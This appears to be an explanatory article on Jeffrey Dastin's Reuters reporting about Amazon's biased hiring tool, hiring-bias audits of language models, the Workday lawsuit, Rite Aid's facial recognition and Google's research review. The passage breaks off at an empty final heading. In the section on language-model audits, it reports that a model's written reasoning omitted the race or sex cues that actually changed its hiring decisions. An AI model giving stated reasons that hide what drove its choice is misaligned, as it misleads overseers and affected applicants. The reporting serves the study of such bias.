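# Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters reporting on AI bias and AI companies

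## Who is Jeffrey Dastin, and what did he report about Amazon's hiring tool?

Jeffrey Dastin is a technology correspondent at Reuters. On October 10, 2018, he reported that a team at Amazon had spent years building software to rate job applicants, that the software had marked down women, and that the company had abandoned the project. Writers on fairness in artificial intelligence (AI) still cite the article. Dastin has since reported, alone or with colleagues, on facial recognition, Google's control over its researchers' papers, and the companies that build the leading AI models.

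Prowly's *Jeffrey Dastin*, an entry in a commercial database of journalists, places him in the San Francisco bureau and lists e-commerce among his subjects. He reported on Amazon repeatedly. In May 2019 he revealed that the company was installing machines to box customer orders, work that thousands of its employees did by hand. He based the story, *Amazon rolls out machines that pack orders and replace jobs* (Reuters, 2019), on accounts from two people who had worked on the project. In November 2021 Kirkham and Dastin reported that five members of Congress had called for a federal privacy law in response to a Reuters report on Amazon's campaign against privacy protections in 25 states. By late 2025 most of his stories were about AI, and another directory page, *Jeffrey Dastin*, lists an August 2026 article on Bill Gates's warnings about the technology.

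Dastin writes news, and the opinions in his stories belong to the people he quotes. For example, *AI's rise stirs excitement, sparks job worries* (Gaffen, Dastin and colleagues, 2025) covered a Reuters conference where the actor Sarah Jessica Parker doubted whether AI can replace a live performer. Dastin seems not to have set out his own views on AI in any public talk or interview. In an interview about the box-packing story, excerpted by the trade site Talking Biz News, he described how he reported it. He had been asking a source about robotic hands when the source told him that this was the wrong story, because Amazon could not yet use such hands widely but could use box-packing machines. He went to events to meet people who might know more, and then had to earn their trust. The number of jobs at stake was the hardest thing to find out. The interview doesn't reveal what he thinks of automation.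 His choice of subjects doesn't either, because a reporter who covers Amazon will write about its failed projects whatever he thinks of the technology.

### Models, training data and unnamed sources

The hiring tool was a collection of machine-learning models, which are programs that use patterns from past examples to turn an input into a judgment, here a resume into a score. An engineer could write a scoring program by hand, giving two points for a degree in computer science and one for each year of experience. With machine learning, engineers instead gather past examples, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's output fits those examples as well as possible. If the examples reflect an old imbalance, the weights may reflect it too. In the Fortune article *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, Meyer (2018) described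 this as one of the big fears about the technique.

Algorithmic bias means that an automated system systematically treats groups of people differently without a relevant reason. A model that ranks certified welders above other people for a welding job is not biased in this sense, because certification is relevant to the work.

For *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Dastin spoke to five anonymous people "familiar with the effort", a phrase that could cover an engineer who wrote the software or a manager who sat in on meetings about it. He published no code, test results or internal documents from the project. Reporters know who their anonymous sources are but don't publish their names, often because the sources could lose their jobs for talking. A news agency that uses such accounts has to judge whether each source was in a position to know, and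 it can be more confident when several people tell the same story. Readers see little of that checking, but they can see how each detail is attributed. The article attributes some details to "the people" in general and others to one person alone.

### What the five people described

Amazon began building the tool in 2014, with a team at its Edinburgh engineering hub that grew to around a dozen people. Low-cost computing power had made machine learning attractive across the industry, and Amazon was about to hire on a very large scale. Its worldwide headcount more than tripled to 575,700 between June 2015 and the article's publication. One of Dastin's five sources told him that everyone wanted a "holy grail," an engine that would take 100 resumes and pick the best five, and Amazon would hire those people.

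The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. It trained the models on resumes that people had sent to Amazon over ten years. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, some of the sources said, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

Dastin's description of the tool leaves two points unclear. He first presented the software as a way to review applicants' resumes, but later in the article he said the team's goal was software that would crawl the web to find people worth recruiting, and he did not explain how the two tasks fitted together. He also did not report what the models had to predict, and mentioned only patterns in the resumes that Amazon had received. Torres (2018), in *Amazon reportedly scraps AI recruiting tool that was biased against women*, a piece for the careers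 site Ladders, wrote that the aim was to learn to tell good hires from bad ones, which may well be right but is not in Dastin's text.

Dastin wrote that by 2015 Amazon had realized the tool's ratings for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. He reported that most of the resumes in the training data had come from men, but did not give a percentage. According to a note on the article's chart of the industry's workforce, Amazon does not disclose the gender breakdown of its technical staff. Torres wrote that about 63% of Amazon's employees were men in 2014, but that figure covers the whole company, so it is a poor guide to who applied for engineering jobs.

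According to the sources, the models lowered the score of a resume that contained the word "women's," for example in a mention of captaining a women's chess club. They also lowered the scores of graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The models gave little weight to skills common to most technical applicants, such as writing various kinds of computer code, which is unsurprising, since a skill that nearly everyone has does little to distinguish candidates. The models gave higher scores to candidates who described themselves with verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured." Only one person mentioned these two verbs, which makes them the least supported detail in this part of the story, though both Meyer and Torres repeated them.

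Amazon then edited the programs to make them neutral to these particular terms. The sources told Dastin that this was no guarantee, because the models might sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Dastin did not report whether anyone looked for or found new forms of discrimination after the edit. Meyer makes a stronger claim in his summary, writing that the team decided it was impossible to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate.

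### Results "almost at random"

Dastin wrote that gender bias was "not the only issue." Problems with the models' data meant that the tool often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and it returned results almost at random. He attributed these claims to "the people," so they have at least as much support as the account of the bias and more than the claim about the two verbs.

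Scores can vary for no good reason and still be lower, on average, for resumes that contain a certain word. The sources described a tool that did not work well for men either, so removing the penalty on women would not have been enough to make it useful. Dastin did not report how large the penalty was, how many women it affected, or how far the edit reduced it.

Dastin wrote that Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had "lost hope for the project," and later in the article that Amazon shut the project down with the technology returning near-random results. He never wrote that it closed because of the bias alone, though readers could easily conclude that from his headline, which describes a tool "that showed bias against women." The dates make that explanation less likely, since Amazon knew about the bias by 2015 and the team seems to have continued for a year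 or more afterwards.

Many readers will have seen a simpler account of why the project ended. *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, a short entry by the London campaign group Privacy International, gives only one reason, that Amazon could not be sure the tool would not learn other ways of discriminating. Meyer's headline gives the same reason, though his text also mentions the random recommendations. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) is closer to Dastin's report, saying that Amazon dissolved the team in part because the system was not finding useful candidates.

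### Did recruiters use the tool?

Dastin's sources told him that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon, however, said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates."

The first version of the story did not include Amazon's denial that recruiters had used the tool. Other outlets republish Reuters articles as they stand at the time, so their copies can keep wording that Reuters later changes. One such copy is Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), dated October 10. In it, Amazon declines to comment on "the recruiting engine or its challenges," and the paragraph goes on to mention the company's commitment to workplace diversity and equality. In the later version, Amazon declines to comment only on the technology's "challenges,"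 and the denial replaces the remark about diversity. After the denial, Dastin added that the company did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

A single variant would prove little, since outlets may trim or reword agency copy, but other accounts support the same conclusion. Torres wrote that an Amazon spokesperson gave Ladders the statement "following the Reuters report," and both her article and Meyer's carry a note that the outlet updated the text to include it. *Amazon scraps sexist AI recruiting tool* (2018), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, already has the new wording, and its time stamp corresponds to about 12:30 a.m. on October 11 in San Francisco. A copy of the Reuters page that the reference site Longterm Wiki captured in March 2026 still has that wording. Most likely, Amazon first declined to comment, saw the story spread,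 and issued its denial within a day.

Whether Amazon's denial contradicts the sources depends on what "evaluate" means. Both statements would be true if recruiters used the ranked list to find names, then read each resume and judged it without regard to the stars. If a low rating meant that nobody opened the resume, the tool did evaluate candidates. The article also describes the tool's task in two ways, which matters because a company might say that software that searches the web for possible recruits doesn't evaluate candidates at all. That is a guess at what Amazon meant, and the company never explained its statement.

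Axios presented Amazon's account as contradicting that of Dastin's sources, but it wrote that recruiters "used" the tool's recommendations, while the sources had said only that recruiters looked at them. The contradiction is clear only with Axios's stronger verb. Dastin's more careful statement, that Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at the recommendations, is the better guide, although a company's silence on a point is weak evidence that it is true. Dastin does not identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool, or estimate how many recruiters saw the ratings or how often.

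### The rest of the article, and what Amazon did next

Dastin also described other companies' use of technology in hiring. The hotel company Hilton and Goldman Sachs were looking to automate parts of the process, and Goldman had built its own tool to match resumes with divisions of the bank. HireVue, a startup near Salt Lake City, analyzed candidates' speech and facial expressions in video interviews. LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, used algorithms to rank candidates for employers, but John Jersin, a vice president there, told Dastin that he would not trust any AI system of the day to make a hiring decision on its own. In a 2017 survey by CareerBuilder, which sells hiring software, about 55% of US human resources managers expected AI to be a regular part of their work within five years.

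The critics in the article were more worried about what outsiders could find out about hiring algorithms. Nihar Shah, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said ways to ensure an algorithm was fair and to explain its results were "still quite far off." Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said applicants could hardly sue over automated screening without knowing it had happened. The ACLU was then challenging a law that allowed the prosecution of researchers and journalists who tested hiring websites for discrimination.

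Amazon kept working on automated hiring. One source told Dastin that the company still used a "much-watered down version" of the engine for simple chores, such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was making a second attempt at automated screening, with a focus on diversity. Amazon has since said on its corporate site that, for some types of roles, machine learning picks out candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their resumes, and recruiters review everyone else. The company says that the tool works fairly and that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it is used. Reuters' *Amazon Unveils Humanized AI Agent for Mass Hiring* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company introduced software to replace face-to-face interviews in its seasonal hiring, which brings in hundreds of thousands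 of workers a year.

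## What does the Amazon case show about bias in automated hiring?

Dastin wrote that Amazon's system "in effect" taught itself to prefer men, but he did not explain how a model can learn a rule that no engineer wrote. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

### How a model can learn to penalize a word

Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people applied to a company, 900 men and 100 women. The company hired 180 of the men (20%) and 10 of the women (10%). The word "women's" appears on 40 of the resumes, all from women, and the company hired 4 of those applicants.

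An engineer now fits a logistic model to these records. This common type of model gives each resume feature a weight, adds up the weights, and converts the total into a probability that the company will hire the applicant. The odds of being hired are the number of people the company hired divided by the number it turned down. If the model has only one feature, the best-fitting weight is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is the odds for resumes with the feature divided by the odds for resumes without it.

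| Invented example | Applicants | Hired | Odds of hiring | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women's" on the resume | 40 | 4 | 4/36 | −0.77 |
| No "women's" | 960 | 186 | 186/774 | |
| A certain sport on the resume | 40 | 5 | 5/35 | −0.51 |
| No such sport | 960 | 185 | 185/775 | |

The odds of hiring are 0.11 with the word "women's" and 0.24 without it, which gives the word a weight of about −0.77. The word cuts an applicant's estimated odds by more than half and lowers the estimated chance of hiring from about 19% to 10%.

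Yet the word is unrelated to skill. The company hired 10% of the women who used it and 10% of the women who didn't (6 of 60). But only women used the word, and the company had hired women at half the rate of equally skilled men, so the model trained on those decisions gave the word a negative weight.

Now the engineer deletes the word. The hiring records haven't changed, so the model can learn the same pattern from a proxy, a feature that correlates with sex or race closely enough for a model to use it in their place. Say that 30 women and 10 men list a certain sport, and that the company hired 3 of those women and 2 of those men. Within each sex, the sport makes no difference to the hiring rate. A model given only the sport still assigns it a weight of about −0.51. The penalty is smaller than before because a quarter of the players are men, who now lose points too.

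Amazon's edit was a repair of this kind. Each model recognized about 50,000 terms, and any that Amazon did not edit could have been a weak proxy for gender. Even ordinary wording can be a proxy. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, a study of how men and women describe themselves, cites evidence that employers may infer gender from such wording even without a name.

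One counterintuitive remedy is to include each applicant's sex in the training data. In the invented example, sex then gets a weight of −0.81, and the weights on the word and the sport drop to zero because neither adds information once sex is included. The engineer can then score every applicant as a man. The remedy works this well only because sex accounts for the whole gap in the example, which would rarely be true of real hiring records.

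### Which kind of model did Amazon build?

In a model that predicts hiring, a shortage of women in the training data does not by itself produce a penalty, though people often explain the Amazon result that way. If the company in the example had hired women at the same 20% rate as men, it would have hired 8 of the 40 applicants who used "women's." The odds of being hired would be one to four with or without the word, so its weight would be zero, even with nine men for every woman.

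A shortage of resumes does make the weights less reliable. If by bad luck the company had hired only 5 of those 40, the weight would be about −0.56, and with good luck it could just as easily have been positive. Amazon split its work into 500 models, so many terms may have appeared on only a handful of resumes in each, which might help explain the tool's near-random results.

A model that scores how closely a resume resembles past resumes can penalize women without using any record of who got hired. In the example, "women's" appears on 4% of past resumes, so a resume that contains it is less typical. One simple scoring method would subtract about 3.2 points for the word, based on the natural logarithm of 0.04/0.96. It would subtract just as much for any other word on 4% of resumes, including one that only men use. Women lose more points overall because nine-tenths of the past resumes are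 from men, which makes the terms that distinguish women's resumes rare.

It is unclear from Dastin's article which kind of model Amazon built. The mention of patterns in past resumes and the plan to search the web for promising people both fit a likeness model slightly better. But a reporter condensing a technical account for general readers could easily leave out that the data also recorded whom Amazon hired. The penalty for "women's" could be evidence of how Amazon's recruiters had treated women only if the models predicted hiring. In that case, it suggests that Amazon had hired applicants with that word on their resumes at a lower rate, for whatever reason.

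Two days after Dastin's story, Rachel Goodman, the ACLU lawyer he had quoted, published *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018). She argued that software that looks for resumes like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce. This is a good argument about such software, but applying it to Amazon involves some guesswork. Dastin described training data made up of applicants' resumes, while Goodman wrote about the company's existing engineers and presumed that few of them had attended the women's colleges that the tool marked down.

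### How others retell the story

Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, publishes Dastin's article as a book chapter, and trade magazines, campaign groups and legal scholars still cite it. Some early summaries were careful. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) called the software a "trial project," although it also said Amazon dropped the software because of the bias.

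Other writers made the tool sound more powerful than it was. Women's Media Center's *Amazon’s now-defunct AI hiring tool was anti-woman* describes software that Amazon "was using to evaluate potential hires," which Amazon denied and which went further than Dastin's sources had. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* describes the tool as "rejecting women candidates," though Dastin reported only that it rated them.

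*Automating Discrimination*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, also says the algorithm rejected applicants, and adds that the engineers gave up "after 500 attempts." The number comes from the 500 models, which were not successive attempts to make one fair tool. A reader who thinks they were will conclude that bias is far harder to remove than Dastin's story indicates. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* changes the story more subtly by saying that Amazon trained the model on a decade of "hiring data" that revealed a tendency to hire men. That detail would show which kind of model Amazon built, but Dastin did not report it.

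The Amazon case is decent evidence that hiring models can, in practice, learn to penalize women from old resumes, even at a company with many skilled engineers, and that removing a few words may not be enough to fix the problem. People outside Amazon don't have the code, the data or any error rates, so they can't check the cause or measure the effect. They also can't tell whether the tool treated women worse than Amazon's own recruiters did, which is the comparison an employer would most need when choosing between software and recruiters. One abandoned project is also little evidence of how often hiring software is biased.

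### What audits of language models have found

Outsiders can run better tests on large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Employers increasingly use them to screen resumes, and researchers can send them as many invented applicants as they like. Researchers usually borrow their design from field experiments on human employers, making pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Any consistent difference in outcome must then come from the name.

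In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 13 models for gender bias. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to giving a candidate a phone screen, then compared its answers for male and female names in 48,048 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for men 1.92 percentage points more often. Ten of the twelve later models answered yes for women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, though the smallest of those gaps is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many models. The other two, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no measurable gap.

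The gaps are small relative to the number of decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the man and the woman different answers in only about 5% of pairs. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in their older generation. They also gave the models only basic facts about each job, such as the firm, title and location, so the test was simpler than real screening.

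Adding realistic detail to a test of hiring bias can change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple tests in which instructions against discrimination brought race and gender gaps close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, consistently favoring women over men and Black candidates over White ones. They suspected that the mentions of diversity in Meta's company description caused the gaps, but gaps of a similar size remained after they removed them.

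Karvonen and Marks also tested proxies for race. They removed the names from resumes and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. As the researchers acknowledge, a college can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

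Reading a model's stated reasons did not help catch the bias. The researchers selected 63 resumes on which changing the apparent race or sex had flipped one model's decision, and neither race nor sex appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them.

Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal representation of each resume rather than deleting words. As a model reads a resume, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about women and over texts about men, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents gender. They did the same for race. Then, as the model read a new resume, they moved its numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps typically fell below 1% and always fell below 2.5%, and the method also reduced the bias from college names. This is better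 evidence of a working repair than anything in the Amazon story, but an employer can use the method only on a model whose internal workings it can edit. The method also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The tilt toward women appears in other settings too. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 resumes in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Resumes with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, which was bound to happen because only the name differed within each pair. It might work less well on real resumes, which contain other clues to gender.

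The gender gap in a model's hiring choices may depend on the format of the question. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between paired resumes with male and female names, and nearly all of them picked the women more often. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reports a study that found the same preference in paired choices but results closer to parity when models rated resumes one at a time. The order of the candidates can matter much more than their sex. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, GPT-4o-mini picked the woman in 54.8% of mixed pairs, but it picked the candidate in one particular position in 92.8% of the same pairs.

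Nobody has established why recent models favor women. One suggestion is that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid older stereotypes. Not every study finds this bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it judged candidates.

These results count against using the Amazon story as proof that hiring software will disadvantage women. But the audits tested general-purpose models, so a company that trains a model on its own past applicants could still end up with one that disadvantages women, as Amazon did.

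### Mobley v. Workday

The critics in Dastin's article thought suing an employer over automated hiring would be extremely difficult. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, instead sued Workday, which supplies hiring software to employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its systems and got none, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours.

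US discrimination law mostly applies to employers, so the court first had to decide whether it also covered a supplier. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge held Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly count as an "agent" of its customers if they had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a seemingly neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group and requires no proof of intent. This kind of claim suits machine learning well because a model can disadvantage a group even when its engineer, like the one in the invented example, had no wish to penalize anyone.

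Part of the dispute is about proxies for race and disability. Mobley's resume lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signaled his race. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge also let stand a claim that the software can screen people out on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. The plaintiffs also allege, and Workday disputes, that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If so, the AI would resemble the likeness model that Goodman described.

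The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools make no hiring decisions and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics." Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out bias through proxies. The model in the invented example has no information about anyone's sex, yet it gives women lower scores on average.

Goodman was partly right to worry that applicants might never know about the software. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday objected that identifying the people affected would be logistically difficult, but the judge replied that the difficulties "do not appear insurmountable," People Matters reported. The applicants still have to show that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the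 group, arguing that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out other Workday arguments, some of which concern the same lack of evidence. Employers decide whether to switch the features on, and Workday says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would weaken the case if it held up, but it relies on what applicants remember hearing and can't show whether the software changed anyone's ranking. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday had handed over contained no ages. Without ages, nobody can measure whether older applicants fared worse.

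The court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of nationwide classes, which Workday says would include millions of people. On March 9, 2027, the judge will hear arguments on that request and on Workday's attempt to break up the group bringing age claims.

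## What did he report on facial recognition and on Google's control of AI research?

In *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (July 2020), Dastin revealed that the American drugstore chain had quietly installed facial recognition in 200 of its roughly 2,400 stores over about eight years. The software compares a face in an image with stored faces and reports likely matches. Rite Aid's cameras hung in plain view, unlike Amazon's hiring tool, an abandoned experiment that few people had seen. The company confirmed the existence and breadth of the program.

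### From watch list to guard

The cameras looked for people Rite Aid had previously seen doing something it considered criminal. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to a security agent's smartphone. The agent checked the match and could tell the customer to leave.

Most of the finer details come from a lawsuit the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed more than three years later. According to the FTC (2023), the watch list held at least tens of thousands of people. Employees added stills from security cameras, photos they took on their phones and occasionally pictures from the police or the news. Rite Aid trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible."

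When a shopper walked in, the software compared the shopper's image with those on the list and calculated a confidence score for a possible match. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its supplier, the guard received both pictures and an instruction, which for most people on the list was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Guards were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct. But they generally didn't see the score, so they couldn't tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

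A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more innocent shoppers. Even a very low error rate can produce many false matches when the software makes enough comparisons. Peter Trepp, the chief executive of Rite Aid's first supplier, FaceFirst, told Reuters that his company ran over 12 trillion comparisons a day without any known complaints. At that volume, one false match per billion comparisons would mean 12,000 false matches a day across FaceFirst's customers.

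### Where Rite Aid put the cameras

Dastin's account of the Amazon tool depended on five unnamed people. For the Rite Aid investigation, Reuters had thousands of pages of internal documents from the company and its suppliers, and interviewed more than 40 people familiar with the systems. Its journalists also made checks that anyone could have repeated, visiting all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020 and finding facial recognition cameras in 33.

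Reuters (2020) described each store's neighborhood using census estimates for the area within a quarter of a mile of the store in Manhattan and three-quarters of a mile in less dense Los Angeles.

| Stores | Visited | With cameras | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer areas | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| Wealthier areas | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Areas of unclear wealth | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Manhattan stores with equal risk rating, White people the largest group | 10 | 2 | 20% |
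| Manhattan stores with equal risk rating, non-White areas | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The income gap would remain however Reuters had classed the ten unclear stores. Even if the six with cameras were all in wealthier areas and the four without were all in poorer ones, the rates would be 59% in poorer areas and 35% in wealthier ones. Reuters also found that stores were more than three times as likely to have the cameras where people of color were the largest group.

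Rite Aid said that the program had nothing to do with race and that it chose stores based on their theft histories, crime data and whether the building was suitable. The last two rows of the table are a partial test of that defense. In 2016 the company's own security department gave 20 stores in higher-earning parts of Manhattan the same rating for risk of loss, yet by 2020 the cameras were mostly in the non-White areas. If Rite Aid had picked ten of those 20 stores at random, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The test is inconclusive because the rating was a broad category and the risk at each store may have changed in four years. Also, if recorded theft was higher in Black and Latino neighborhoods, a company that followed only theft records would put more cameras there, an example of disparate impact.

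The store visits established where the cameras were, but could not show how often matches were wrong or whether the software made more mistakes with Black customers. Placement matters even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, because the people scanned most often will get the most false matches. Census figures describe the people who live near a store, who may differ from its shoppers, particularly in Manhattan.

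### What Reuters found about errors

Reuters had testimony and examples of errors, but no error rate. All ten current and former security agents who discussed FaceFirst said it regularly misidentified people. One, who worked in a Black neighborhood of Detroit, said the system "doesn't pick up Black people well." Another person said blurry or badly angled photos could set off 500 hits in an hour across the country. At one store, an agent showed Reuters a series of alerts, including one that matched a Black man with an Asian person. Trepp said facial recognition generally works well whatever a person's skin tone.

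Tristan Jackson-Stankunas, a Black customer in Los Angeles, said a manager ordered him to leave a store in 2016 because of a photo of another Black man who looked nothing like him. He filed a complaint with a state agency a week later, which makes his account more credible. The store had FaceFirst by then, but Reuters could not confirm that the software, rather than an employee, had made the match.

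Rite Aid began moving to a second supplier, DeepCam, in 2018. Staff told Reuters that DeepCam's system was much more accurate, according to Gizmodo's summary of the investigation. DeepCam worked with a Chinese firm whose largest outside investor was a government fund, and Senator Marco Rubio called the potential link to China "outrageous." Reuters found no evidence that Rite Aid's data went to China.

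The company said that the system reduced violence and theft, that signs informed customers about it, and that it relied on "multiple layers of meaningful human review." Reporters found no notice in more than a third of the stores where they saw the cameras.

After Reuters sent Rite Aid its findings, the company said it had stopped using the software, and later said it had turned off all the cameras. It cited a wider rethinking of facial recognition by large technology companies. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had all limited their work or sales in the field by then. Fortune (2023) wrote that the investigation triggered the decision, and the timing makes this likely. Reuters had been in contact with Rite Aid since February, but the company announced the end of its eight-year program only after seeing the findings.

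### The FTC's complaint and the five-year ban

On December 19, 2023, the FTC sued Rite Aid and proposed a settlement. It alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers from false matches. Some of the allegations resembled what Reuters had reported, but the FTC also drew on alert records from December 2019 to July 2020, which let it examine errors much more closely.

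In those months employees recorded thousands of false matches, although they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. More than 5,000 alerts occurred over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the list. One picture from a store in the Bronx set off over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. That picture accounted for nearly 5% of the company's alerts in the period, which implies more than 20,000 in total.

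The recorded outcomes must come from Rite Aid's second system, since the first had no way to log them. So the software that staff had described to Reuters as more accurate still produced thousands of false alerts. The records don't give an overall error rate, because employees left most alerts unresolved and may have been more likely to log the obvious mistakes.

According to FTC figures for the whole chain, about 80% of Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, compared with only about 40% of the stores with facial recognition. Stores in other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the technology. Some of that gap reflects Rite Aid's focus on big cities when installing it. Reuters had largely removed that factor by comparing stores within two big cities.

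The evidence on accuracy by race is less direct. In areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. In its press release, the FTC concluded that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in those areas. That is a reasonable inference from the scores, but the complaint contains no false-match rate for any racial group.

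Several allegations cast doubt on Rite Aid's claim of meaningful human review. Its policy called for one or two hours of training, and it never taught employees how to compare faces. When an alert called for observing a customer or providing service, employees more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them. In one case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair." In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. A careful look at the two pictures would have prevented at least the first mistake.

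The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. A federal judge entered the order on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

In its statement on the settlement, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, which it said concerned a "pilot program" in a limited number of stores. The program ran for about eight years and reached 200 stores, so that description is odd. The company also said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began, so Dastin's article may have prompted the investigation, though the FTC's press release does not mention Reuters.

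The ban had little time to affect Rite Aid, which closed its last 89 stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Governments considering rules for AI have relied partly on published studies of bias and privacy, some of them written by researchers at companies that sell AI. On December 23, 2020, Paresh Dave and Dastin reported that Google had tightened its control over its scientists' papers that year. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described a new "sensitive topics" review that began in June, according to three employees.

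Google already checked papers for problems such as disclosing trade secrets. Under the new procedure, it also asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. Internal webpages listed dozens of these, including face analysis, the categorization of people by race or gender, China, the oil industry, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. According to one page, seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

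Dave and Dastin found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to portray its technology negatively. They had the most evidence about one of them, a study of the systems that choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone," and added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed all references to Google products. A draft that Reuters reviewed raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization, while the published paper said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The published version also omitted credit to Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine.

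The second paper used Google Translate. One source said the authors softened a reference to the product's mistakes at the request of company reviewers. The published version still mentioned the need to fix inaccurate translations, but not in the sentence that named the product.

The third paper showed that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. A person familiar with the matter said that a draft had discussed possible violations of copyright and European privacy law, and that the authors removed that discussion after company reviews. An employee described more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers.

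Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if the company blocked papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review. Google declined to comment for the article. Earlier that month, Jeff Dean, who oversaw the research division, had said in a statement that Google supported work on AI ethics and was improving its review process, and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. The three cases are good evidence that Google sometimes intervened in how its scientists described its products, but they don't show how common this was.

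Mitchell's co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had left Google about three weeks before the article appeared. She said the company fired her for questioning an order not to publish a paper on the harms of AI that imitates human language, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dave and Dastin wrote that they could not determine whether her paper had gone through the new procedure.

### What Google changed

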